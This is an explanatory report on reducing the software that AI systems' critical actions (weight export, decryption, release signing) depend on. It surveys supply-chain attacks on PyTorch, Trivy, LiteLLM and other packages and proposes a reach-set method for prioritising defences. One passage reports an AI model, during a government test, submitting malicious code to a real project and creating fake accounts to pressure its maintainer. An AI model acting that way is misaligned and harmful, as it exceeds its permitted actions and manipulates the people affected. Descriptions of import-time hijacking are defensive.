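# Reducing and hardening the software around critical actions in AI systems

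## What AI software depends on, and what it means to minimise it

Supply-chain minimisation means reducing the outside software, and the number of outside parties, that can influence a computer system's most sensitive operations. The term is not settled. The practice draws on trusted-computing research, debloating (removing code that a particular use of a program does not need), package security and formal verification. It matters to AI developers because outsiders wrote most of the software around a model, and much of that software runs with the same permissions as the code that guards the model.

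*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes a software supply chain as the sequence of steps that produces a piece of software. A developer writes code, combines it with outside code in a build, and publishes the result for others to download and run. A dependency is software made by someone else that a program needs in order to be built or run.

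### One service, from top to bottom

A company might answer questions with a language model through a service written in Python. The company's own code may be a few hundred lines that check each request, pass it to the model and return the answer. That code relies on a serving library such as vLLM, which groups requests from many users into batches and manages the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM calls PyTorch, a framework that expresses a neural network as operations on large arrays of numbers. For the heavy arithmetic, PyTorch uses numerical libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices. Those libraries reach the GPU through a driver. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can affect the whole machine.

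Companies usually start from a container image, a bundle of an application and the files it needs, rather than assemble these layers by hand. The image includes the upper layers but not the kernel, because a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. *Machine Learning Containers Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes an official image for TensorFlow, another machine-learning framework. The image had 39 layers and a compressed size of 2.66 gigabytes, and anyone who built on it inherited everything in it. To trace where the files in such images came from, the researchers had to look for packages from three package managers: APT for the operating system, pip for Python, and Conda for several languages.

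Other software can change the finished service without ever running in it. Build servers compile and test each change, and often hold the credentials for publishing the result. Deployment tools choose which image starts on which machine and give the image its passwords and keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues identify four places where an attacker could alter a program before it reaches its users: the source code, the build system, the dependencies and the repository that distributes the finished package.

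AI agents can also bring in third-party programs through "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that users extend with skills. Marketplaces offered over a million skills in May 2026.

Many organisations could not draw this map for their own systems. In Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so 78% is about 14 people. However, they were attending a workshop on the subject, so they probably knew more about it than most.

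### Where packages come from, and when they run

Most of the Python layers come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. JavaScript, the language of most web interfaces and many developer tools, has a similar registry called npm. Anyone can open an account and publish a package under any unused name, and nobody has to approve the code first. A package's maintainers, the people who are allowed to publish new versions of it, may be a company's staff or one volunteer.

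An installer such as pip starts from a list of package names and acceptable versions. It downloads each package, reads that package's own list, and fetches those packages too, until nothing is missing. Packages that are installed only because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. For example, vLLM lists the web framework FastAPI, which depends on Starlette, which depends on AnyIO, which depends on idna, a small package for domain names in non-Latin scripts. The author of the question-answering service may never have heard of idna. If the lists give version ranges and nobody has fixed exact versions, the installer normally takes the newest release that fits, so a new release can be in the company's service a day after its maintainer uploads it.

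A package does not have to wait for the service to call one of its functions. It has three earlier chances to run code:

- **At installation.** If a Python package comes as source code, pip runs the package's build script, with the permissions of whoever started the installation. Ready-built Python packages skip this step. npm packages can declare installation scripts of their own.
- **At import.** When a program loads a Python module, the interpreter executes every top-level statement in the file. A module that does nothing but define functions is harmless at this point, but nothing forces an author to write it that way.
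- **At interpreter start.** Python reads certain small configuration files, with the ending .pth, each time it starts, and executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package that installs such a file gets to run in every Python program in that environment, including programs that never load the package. Attackers used this route in the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models.

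Once the code is running, it can access everything the process can. Python does not isolate packages from one another within a process, so idna could in principle read the model from memory, copy the service's passwords or replace a PyTorch function with its own version.

### Critical actions and what they rest on

For most of what a service does, this is a tolerable risk. It is much less tolerable for a critical action, an operation whose misuse would do grave harm. Four examples recur in AI development:

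- decrypting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, since anyone who has them can run the model without its developer;
- exporting the weights, that is, copying them out of the protected cluster or approving such a copy;
- signing a release, which causes other machines to accept a piece of software as genuine;
- granting permissions, including the permission to do any of the other things on this list.

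Ordinary software carries out each of these actions. The tool that approves an export may well be a small Python web service that depends on FastAPI, idna and many other packages.

The trusted computing base (TCB) for such an action is everything that must work correctly for the action to stay safe. Nibaldi (1979), writing at the research organisation MITRE, defined the TCB as the totality of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly counts the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. Read literally, both definitions exclude idna, because it protects nothing. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) instead defines the TCB as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from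 the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. By that definition, idna belongs to the TCB of any export tool that loads it, whatever its author meant it for. The 1992 definition is the useful one for dependencies because it covers all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a given security property to hold.

An access decision may require searching databases and sending messages to distant servers, but Lampson and colleagues point out that a very simple algorithm can check afterwards that the collected evidence justifies access. With the right design, only that checker, the encryption and the keys need to be in the TCB. A failure anywhere else may then cause access to be wrongly refused, but not wrongly granted.

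Attack surface is a different measure. NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. More loosely, the term means the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. A library that reads only internal files can be in the TCB but hard to reach from the network. An attacker could still reach it through its maintainer's PyPI account, which a diagram of the company's network would not show.

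### From economy of mechanism to microkernels

The argument for keeping the trusted part small goes back to the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles, the first of which is economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still taught from the original page. The reason for the rule is that a mistake that opens an improper path to data does not show up in normal use, because users do not normally try such paths. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which only works if there are few lines. The sixth principle, least privilege, is that every program should run with the fewest permissions its job needs. One benefit is that there are fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

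The idea of a security kernel is slightly older. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. It proposed a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data or to other programs. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and "small enough" for complete analysis and testing. The security kernel was the software part of this mechanism. Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the third requirement.

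The Anderson report also noted that when the manufacturer rather than the customer maintains the operating system, the customer cannot certify that nobody has hidden a "trap door" in it. The report proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having cleared people write them in a secure environment. This is minimisation in both senses, because the customer would depend on less code and fewer parties.

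*Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) examined how much the security-critical software in an existing system could be reduced. The system was Multics, a large time-sharing system designed with security in mind from the start. The programs that could compromise its security came to about 54,000 lines, and perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on them. The team estimated that its changes together could reduce this to about 26,000 lines. Trial implementations supported roughly 12,000 lines of the saving, most of it from the login and accounting service, where fewer than 1,000 of 10,000 lines needed to be in the kernel. Another 8,000 lines of the saving came from rewriting assembly language in a higher-level language, which makes code easier to read but removes no functions. The rest of the saving was a projection.

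Moving the dynamic linker (which connects programs to one another as they run) out of the kernel reduced the attack surface proportionally more than the code. It removed about 4% of the kernel's code, but 11% of the points at which user programs could call into the kernel. The Air Force suspended the wider project in October 1976, before anyone had built and certified the new kernel.

The same report defines "depends on" strictly. One module depends on another if showing that the first works correctly requires assuming that the second does. Calling a function creates such a dependency, and so does sharing memory that both modules can write to. Packages in a single Python process share memory this way, so nearly all of them depend on all the others by the Multics definition.

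Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that kernels tended to be rather large, complex and unstructured because they had to hold every trusted function. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, had already suggested thinking of a secure system as a set of separate machines, some of which contain trusted functions. The kernel then has little to do except keep the parts from interfering with each other when they share one computer. Microkernels apply much the same idea to operating systems in general. The kernel handles little more than memory protection, scheduling and message passing, while file systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes.

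AI software has been getting larger. Zhang and colleagues found that PyTorch alone had grown by about half a million lines a year on average. An average year's growth is roughly nine times the size of all the Multics code that its designers considered overwhelming to audit. Line counts are hard to compare across languages, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Nobody is going to read the whole stack line by line, so the realistic aim is to shrink the part that a critical action depends on.

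### Two dangers

Minimisation addresses two dangers that call for different measures. The first is an accidental flaw in code the software includes. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, let an attacker run code on a server by typing text into a web form. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Log4j sat as many as twelve layers down in some programs' dependencies, which made patching slow because several packages in between might each need an update first. The second danger is a malicious release by someone able to publish the software, whether a maintainer, an insider at a software company or someone who has stolen either one's credentials. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted a Trojan horse in the update process for network software, which put back doors in the systems of thousands of companies and the US government.

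An accidental flaw harms a program only if the program runs the faulty code in a way an attacker can exploit. Whether it does is a sensible question to ask, though it is hard to answer with certainty and often undecidable in the mathematical sense. Asking it helps little against a malicious release, because the attacker chooses where the hostile code goes and can put it in the part that runs at import or at interpreter start.

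So a measure can protect against malicious releases without removing existing flaws, or the reverse. Pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of a package, blocks later malicious releases but leaves every flaw in the current version. If nobody ever updates the pin, known flaws stay for longer. Rewriting a library's file parser in a safer programming language removes flaws but does not stop a maintainer from shipping hostile code in the next version. Deleting the unused half of a library removes the flaws in that half, but the same people still publish the rest. Dropping the library altogether reduces both dangers, provided its replacement does not bring in as much code or as many publishers.

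Making an agent smaller also doesn't remove the need to separate its parts. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including one built to be minimal. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code would also control the file-access code.

These points suggest an order of work. The first step is to find the software near a critical action, since most of the stack is not near one and effort is limited. The second is to remove what the action does not need, because removed code needs no further defence. The third is to move the action away from software that has to stay but need not share its process or machine. The fourth is to control which new software and new versions may enter. The last is to apply the most laborious methods, such as rewriting and mathematical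 proof, to the code that is left. Schroeder and colleagues sorted their redesigns in much the same way, into functions to take out of the kernel, functions to put in separate processes, and a remainder to restructure so that someone could verify it. They had no step for controlling what enters, which Multics needed less because it did not install its supervisor from a public registry.

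## How attackers have reached AI systems through their dependencies

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often named to resemble popular ones so that people will install them by mistake. The attacks that have mattered most to AI developers put hostile code into packages that people were already using. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers do this by exploiting a project's insecure release process or by stealing keys from developers who have just installed compromised software. They then use the stolen keys to compromise the next project, and repeat the process for as long as it yields more keys.

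In an early case from December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, unfinished versions for people who want the newest features, depended on a package called torchtriton that the project kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so an attacker could upload a malicious package under it without access to PyTorch's code or accounts. Because pip gave priority to the PyPI copy, people who used pip to install the Linux nightly between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. When a program imported it, the package collected system details and private files, including SSH keys, which log a user in to other machines.

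In December 2024, attackers compromised the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular library of computer-vision models. An automated job on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, ran text from outsiders' proposed changes as commands. The attackers used this to publish two releases containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner. The maintainers removed them, but within days the attackers published two more, using a PyPI token (a password for programs) that nobody had revoked.

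### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free scanner owned by Aqua Security, looks for known flaws in packages and container images. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. The first break-in was in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub and extracted a privileged access token (Aqua Security, *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation*, 2026). Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a type of job that an outsider can start by proposing a change, but that has access to the project's secrets.

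Trivy's maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they missed some. Starting at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used the credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, through the project's release automation. They also used them to move 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, a ready-made step that projects add to their pipelines to run the scanner, and all seven tags on a companion step, setup-trivy.

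A tag is a label that points to a specific state of the code, and anyone with enough control over the repository can point it to different code. A pipeline that used the tag for a 2022 version of trivy-action therefore fetched the attackers' code on its next run, even though the victim had updated nothing. The scan still ran and gave its usual output. Pipelines that specified the exact commit hash (a fingerprint of the code) instead of a tag kept getting the old code.

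Aqua Security says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that evening, but users were exposed for longer. According to the maintainers' advisory in GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), users were exposed to the malicious scanner for about three hours and to the compromised trivy-action for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions as container images, and made internal Aqua repositories public.

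The malicious code looked for any cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and package-publishing tokens that the pipeline could reach. According to Akamai, this appears to have exposed the secrets of every organisation whose pipeline ran Trivy in that period. That is probably an upper limit, since some thefts fail and some pipelines hold nothing worth taking. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group already known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua Security says the name could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

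Aqua also sells a commercial version of Trivy and reports no sign that the attack reached that version. The company builds it outside GitHub, with separate credentials, and adds code from the free version only after a delay and a review. Aqua has an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is believable because a release that existed for three hours is unlikely to get through a process with a deliberate delay.

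The stolen credentials were soon used in other attacks. According to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*, self-spreading malware compromised nearly 50 npm packages. The attackers also altered the GitHub step for KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx.

LiteLLM also ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explains how the scanner had access to the project's publishing passwords. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version. All the pipeline's jobs, from tests to releases, shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for PyPI and the container registries. Trivy needed to read the code it scanned, but it did not need these passwords. The founders currently believe that a compromised version of Trivy read them during a routine scan.

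An inventory of LiteLLM's packages would have missed its dependency on Trivy, because Trivy was not part of LiteLLM and LiteLLM's users did not install it. Trivy could still affect what those users installed, because it ran in the same environment as the keys used to publish LiteLLM.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed the project's pipeline and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a review of the source would not have found the malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), and sent what it found to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

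LiteLLM is an unusually good place to find credentials because companies use it as a gateway to many model providers, so one installation may hold the keys to all of them. None of the maintainers reported stolen model weights. But if a machine serves a company's own model, its cloud credentials can often give access to the storage that holds the weights, and an attacker who has those credentials no longer needs the malware.

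### Why the second version ran without LiteLLM

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM as a gateway, and it ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 had the same code there and added litellm_init.pth, one of the files that Python reads each time it starts. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that any use of Python in that environment therefore triggered the malware, even if no program imported LiteLLM. Running tests would trigger it, as would running pip, which is itself a Python program.

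PyPI describes the malware as running on install. That is nearly right for version 1.82.8, which ran when another Python process started, usually soon after installation. It is less accurate for version 1.82.7, which could remain inactive after installation until something loaded the gateway.

The difference matters for the many people who had LiteLLM installed without choosing it. Integrity360, a security company, lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among the AI frameworks that install it as a transitive dependency. A developer whose own code never used LiteLLM could still lose every credential on the machine if version 1.82.8 was installed.

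### How long, and how many

LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI counts 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report, and 2 hours 32 minutes from the upload to the quarantine that stopped further downloads. It also counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. An early news report, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), put the number at just over 40,000.

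PyPI's figures are more consistent. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. From this, PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. If the exposure had lasted only 40 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 3,000 a minute, well above normal traffic for all versions combined.

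The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of victims. Build servers install the same package repeatedly, and some of them hold no secrets, but one download into a shared image can reach many machines.

People who had pinned an earlier version and users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe. The image's build pinned its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed an unpinned copy between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, a much longer period than its estimate of the exposure.

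The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the compromise came to light when the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. A bug in the malware started new processes without end until the machine failed, and Trend Micro argues that without the bug the theft might well have gone on unnoticed. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. The update log in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. The closure suggests that the attackers may have held more than a PyPI password, although LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source.

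Three days later the same campaign reached Telnyx, a library for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs identifies versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 as malicious. PyPI also attributes this compromise to a token exposed through Trivy. This time, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but the compromised package had already been available for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. Fewer people use Telnyx, which may be why the first report took longer to arrive.

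Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. A company's domain can appear in such an archive because of one employee's laptop, so the figure counts organisations with something exposed, not corporate networks that attackers entered.

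### May to early October: worms, and an AI model as attacker

Malware that steals publishing credentials can use them to publish itself. This makes it a worm, a program that spreads without further help from its author. The best-known example in npm is Shai-Hulud, which first appeared in September 2025.

A variant caused another wave on 11 May 2026. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The packages included the libraries that developers use to call Mistral AI's models, and a PyPI package from Guardrails AI. TeamPCP claimed responsibility, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). At TanStack, a family of web development packages, a change proposed by an outsider could write to a cache that the release job also used, so the attackers did not need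 a stolen password to start. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change, and the release job picked up the attackers' code from the cache. The malicious packages passed checks of their origin because the project's real pipeline had built them.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model, which had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to the project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

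On 23 September 2026, attackers compromised two packages from MemTensor, whose MemOS software gives language models and AI agents long-term memory. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported the compromise the same day. One package was MemoryOS, a Python library on PyPI. The other was an npm plugin for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Both contained the same program, sckit, with versions for Windows, macOS and Linux.

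In the plugin, the malware ran when OpenClaw started and each time the assistant looked something up in its memory; in the Python library, it ran on import. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, points out that npm's option for blocking installation scripts gave no protection because the malware did nothing during installation. Sckit searched for credentials for npm, PyPI, GitHub, cloud services and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* adds that the plugin exposed users' prompts to the attackers, so anyone who had pasted a password into a conversation had to assume it was stolen.

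Researchers had not agreed on how the attackers got in. Socket, the security company where Zanki works, noticed that the malicious npm releases came from an account that had published legitimate ones, but that these releases bypassed the project's usual pipeline, which suggests the account was stolen. SafeDep found that someone had added code to MemTensor's automated jobs to capture the publishing tokens just before a release. These findings are compatible, since anyone can use a token captured in a job to publish from anywhere, but they don't explain how the attackers gained permission to change the jobs.

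Sckit contained commands for publishing to npm and PyPI with stolen credentials, so it could in principle spread from one registry to the other. Antipov reports that, as of 28 September, investigators had confirmed only the two MemTensor packages and no onward spread. Headlines about a worm that took over both registries were therefore somewhat exaggerated. Sckit was also not the first campaign to hit both, since the May wave had already done so.

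A smaller case on 8 October shows how little a sandbox may help. Tensorlake runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Attackers published a malicious version of its npm library, which gets about 12,000 downloads a week. The malicious code ran during installation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that developers install the library on their own workstations and build servers, outside Tensorlake's isolated environments. The sandbox worked as designed but did not protect those machines. Researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after publication.

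### October 2026: LiteLLM again

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project ran releases through a private repository, replaced the stored PyPI password with short-lived credentials, signed its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to publish. On 21 October attackers nevertheless published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and the container registries.

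LiteLLM first said that the attackers had entered an internal system through a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens in log files. Two days later, Wang (2026) corrected this in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM had put a configuration file into a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

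On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to an owner of its GitHub organisation and had no limits on its scope. The attacker took the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the changes are made with that type of token.

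From there the attacker ran jobs in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Wang reports that the attacker was particularly interested in keys for the companies that supply LiteLLM with model access. The attacker then tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch the package from a lookalike source, but the approval rules blocked the change. The attacker used the owner's token to switch those rules off.

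Publishing still required two parties. One was normally the account on the office laptop, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could ship fixes more often. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang argues that the change made no decisive difference because an owner could have removed the rule anyway. This seems right, but removing it would have left another conspicuous log entry, which the attacker was evidently trying to avoid. The more basic fault is that one stolen credential could be used both to break the rule and to remove it.

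The March attackers bypassed the pipeline using a publishing password they had obtained. In October the attacker took over the pipeline itself, which built and signed the malicious package as it would any other. The official container image had been safe in March, but in October several of its tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", delivered the malicious build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. The malicious PyPI package was available from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe on both occasions.

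Socket estimated that LiteLLM was downloaded 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security. If the share of unpinned installations was still what PyPI had calculated for March, the malicious release would have been downloaded roughly 95,000 to 120,000 times during its 104 minutes on PyPI. The malware again used Python's startup files. Besides cloud and developer credentials, it searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, and tried to extract model providers' keys from the databases of LiteLLM gateways.

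### Whether the victims needed the component

Whether a victim needed the compromised component is partly a matter of judgement. In the table below, "needed" means that the victim could not easily have done the same work without running that component in that environment. A scanner, for example, can be useful without being needed in the environment that publishes releases. For packages with many kinds of users, the table gives the answer for the typical victim.

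| Incident | Point of entry | Authority gained | Did the victim need the component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | A package name that nobody had registered on PyPI | The user's files, once a program imported the package | Some needed torchtriton, but nobody needed the PyPI copy |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | A build job that ran outsiders' text as commands, then an unrevoked token | Publishing releases, and so running code on users' machines | Mostly yes, but rarely the newest version |
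| Trivy, March 2026 | A misconfigured GitHub job and incomplete replacement of credentials | The secrets of pipelines that ran the scanner | Not beside the publishing keys; the scan could run elsewhere |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing passwords that Trivy could read | Whatever the user's Python processes could reach | Gateway users yes; many who received it through another package no |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | A publishing token exposed through Trivy | Whatever the user's Python processes could reach | Yes for telephone features, though direct web requests could replace it |
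| TanStack, Mistral AI and others, May 2026 | At TanStack, a cache that outsiders' jobs shared with the release job | Publishing rights over many packages, and developers' secrets | Varied; a library for calling a model is often replaceable by direct web requests |
| AISI test, July 2026 | A malicious contribution, with pressure from fake accounts | No resulting harm, according to the institute | No; a maintainer can refuse any contribution |
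| MemTensor, September 2026 | Publishing tokens captured in the project's own jobs; first access unknown | Developers' secrets and, through the plugin, users' prompts | Usually no; the plugin is an optional addition |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Unconfirmed, possibly stolen publishing credentials | Secrets on the machine that installed the library | Customers yes, but not on machines that hold publishing keys |
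| LiteLLM, October 2026 | An unrevoked key to an experimental agent platform | Ownership of all the project's repositories, then access to users' machines | LiteLLM did not need the platform to make releases; for users, as in March |

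## Judging how close a dependency is to a critical action

Removing or isolating software takes time, so a developer has to decide which components to deal with first. A sensible basis is proximity, meaning how directly a component could cause, alter or block a critical action if an attacker controlled it. Import steps are easy to count because package managers already keep the necessary lists, but the count may be a poor measure of proximity. By that measure, a package that an export tool imports itself would be one step away, while a package that arrives through nine others would be ten steps away and could presumably wait.

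### Why import steps mislead

In an ordinary Python process, a package ten steps down the dependency tree can do whatever a package at the top can do. Suppose the export tool makes its decision in a function called approve, in a module called policy. The tool also loads FastAPI, which brings in idna, a small domain-name package four steps down. Python keeps a table of the modules a process has loaded, and any code in the process can use it to reach them. A malicious release of idna could look up policy in that table and replace approve with a function that always returns "yes". If policy had not loaded yet, idna could register a hook to replace approve when policy loads. This takes a few lines of code and works even if nobody calls any of idna's functions.

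Other languages and platforms have the same problem. Contrast Security, a security company, told NIST that imported software runs "with the full privilege of the application using it". *Research on Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps* (2021) explains that Android isolates apps from one another, but a library still shares the permissions and process of the app that includes it. The *Glossary* of the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems already includes this idea in its definition of a Trojan horse, an apparently useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authority of the process that invoked it.

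An import count also leaves out software that the process never imports, such as the Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. It can also make a dependency look closer to a critical action than it is. A dashboard about exports may import a charting library directly, but if the dashboard runs on another machine and holds no credentials, the library is far from the export.

### Four tests

It is more useful to ask what an attacker who controlled the component could do with it. Four questions cover the main routes, and one "yes" is enough:

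1. Does the component run in the process that performs the action?
2. Can it change that process's code, settings or inputs?
3. Can it obtain credentials for the action?
4. Does it build or deploy the software that performs the action?

**Running in the process.** This question applies to every package in the Python environment, even one that the program never imports, because any of them could have installed a startup file. Researchers have built systems that restrict individual packages within a process, which would change some of the answers to "no". *Pyronia* (2019) lets a developer list the files, devices and network destinations that each library function may use, and blocks the rest, but it needs support from the language runtime and the operating system. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) proposes that packages declare their permissions.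 A package that uses metaprogramming (code that inspects or alters other code) would need a permission that includes all the others, because it could reach the resources they protect. *NodeShield* (2025), a similar system for JavaScript, cannot contain native code or subprocesses. PyTorch and the numerical libraries beneath it are largely native code, so an AI service would probably have to exempt its largest dependencies from such a system.

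**Changing the process.** A monitoring agent with administrator rights can rewrite the export tool's files or alter its memory. A package's installation script can do the same if someone runs it as the administrator, even if they installed the package for an unrelated purpose. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) reports that people often install Python packages with administrator rights.

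Inputs need more judgement, since every process takes input from somewhere. The answer should be "yes" only if a false input could cause a wrong approval. If the export tool checks an approver's signature on each request, the web page that forwards the request cannot forge an approval. If the tool instead relies on a message from the web page that the user is authorised, all the software behind the web page can approve exports. The *Glossary* includes a similar caveat that a TCB can enforce a policy correctly only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as each user's clearance.

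**Obtaining credentials.** An attacker with the right credentials can copy the weights directly, without using the export tool, or sign in as someone who can approve the copy. The question therefore covers anything that can read the relevant keys from memory, environment variables, configuration files, backups or logs, and anything that can issue new keys.

**Building or deploying.** These dependencies include compilers, build servers and the tools that select which image starts on which machine. They may have no access to the finished service, but they determine what code it runs.

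### The reach set

Asking the four questions once is not enough, as the Trivy case shows. For a company that used LiteLLM in an export tool, LiteLLM would get a "yes" because it ran in the tool's process. The answers for Trivy would all be "no" because it never touched the company's machines, but whoever controlled Trivy could publish LiteLLM and, through it, control the export tool.

A directed graph can represent such chains. Its nodes are programs, machines, accounts and keys, and it has an edge from A to B if whoever controls A can change B or act as B. The critical action's reach set is every component with a path to the action. To find it, a developer starts with the process that performs the action, applies the four tests, and adds every component that gets a "yes". The developer then uses the same tests to find what could change or act as each added component, and repeats this until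 no new components turn up.

The table applies this to an imaginary export tool.

| Component | Direct answer to the four tests | Path to the export |
|---|---|---|
| idna, four imports down | Yes: it runs in the process | idna → export tool |
| Monitoring agent with administrator rights | Yes: it can change the process | Agent → export tool |
| Log server that stores access tokens by mistake | Yes: it can obtain credentials | Log server → approver's account → export |
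| Job that builds and releases the tool | Yes: it builds the tool | Release job → export tool |
| Scanner that runs inside the release job | No | Scanner → release job → export tool |
| idna's maintainer account on PyPI | No | Account → idna → export tool |
| Charting library in a separate, read-only dashboard | No | None |

Proximity seems to have no accepted metric. The reach set is constructed from the definition of the TCB. An action is safe only as long as every component with a path to it behaves correctly, while components without a path can misbehave without making it unsafe. Lampson and colleagues drew this distinction in 1992.

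The nearest published precedent is AStRA, a model that *SoK* (Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) uses to organise 76 works on supply-chain defences. An AStRA graph has four kinds of node: principals (people and organisations), resources (tools and services), steps, and artifacts such as source code or packages. Principals use resources, resources carry out steps, and steps turn some artifacts into others. AStRA is meant to show how one compromise causes another. If an attacker takes over a build machine and injects code during compilation, an ordinary dependency graph doesn't change, because the package still depends on the same libraries. A diagram of the build steps adds some information, but it doesn't show which machine performed the step or who authorised it.

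AStRA uses a graph without cycles to describe how a piece of software came to exist. A developer could take many of the edges for a reach set from this graph, but a reach graph also has many cycles, because any two packages in the same Python process can change each other.

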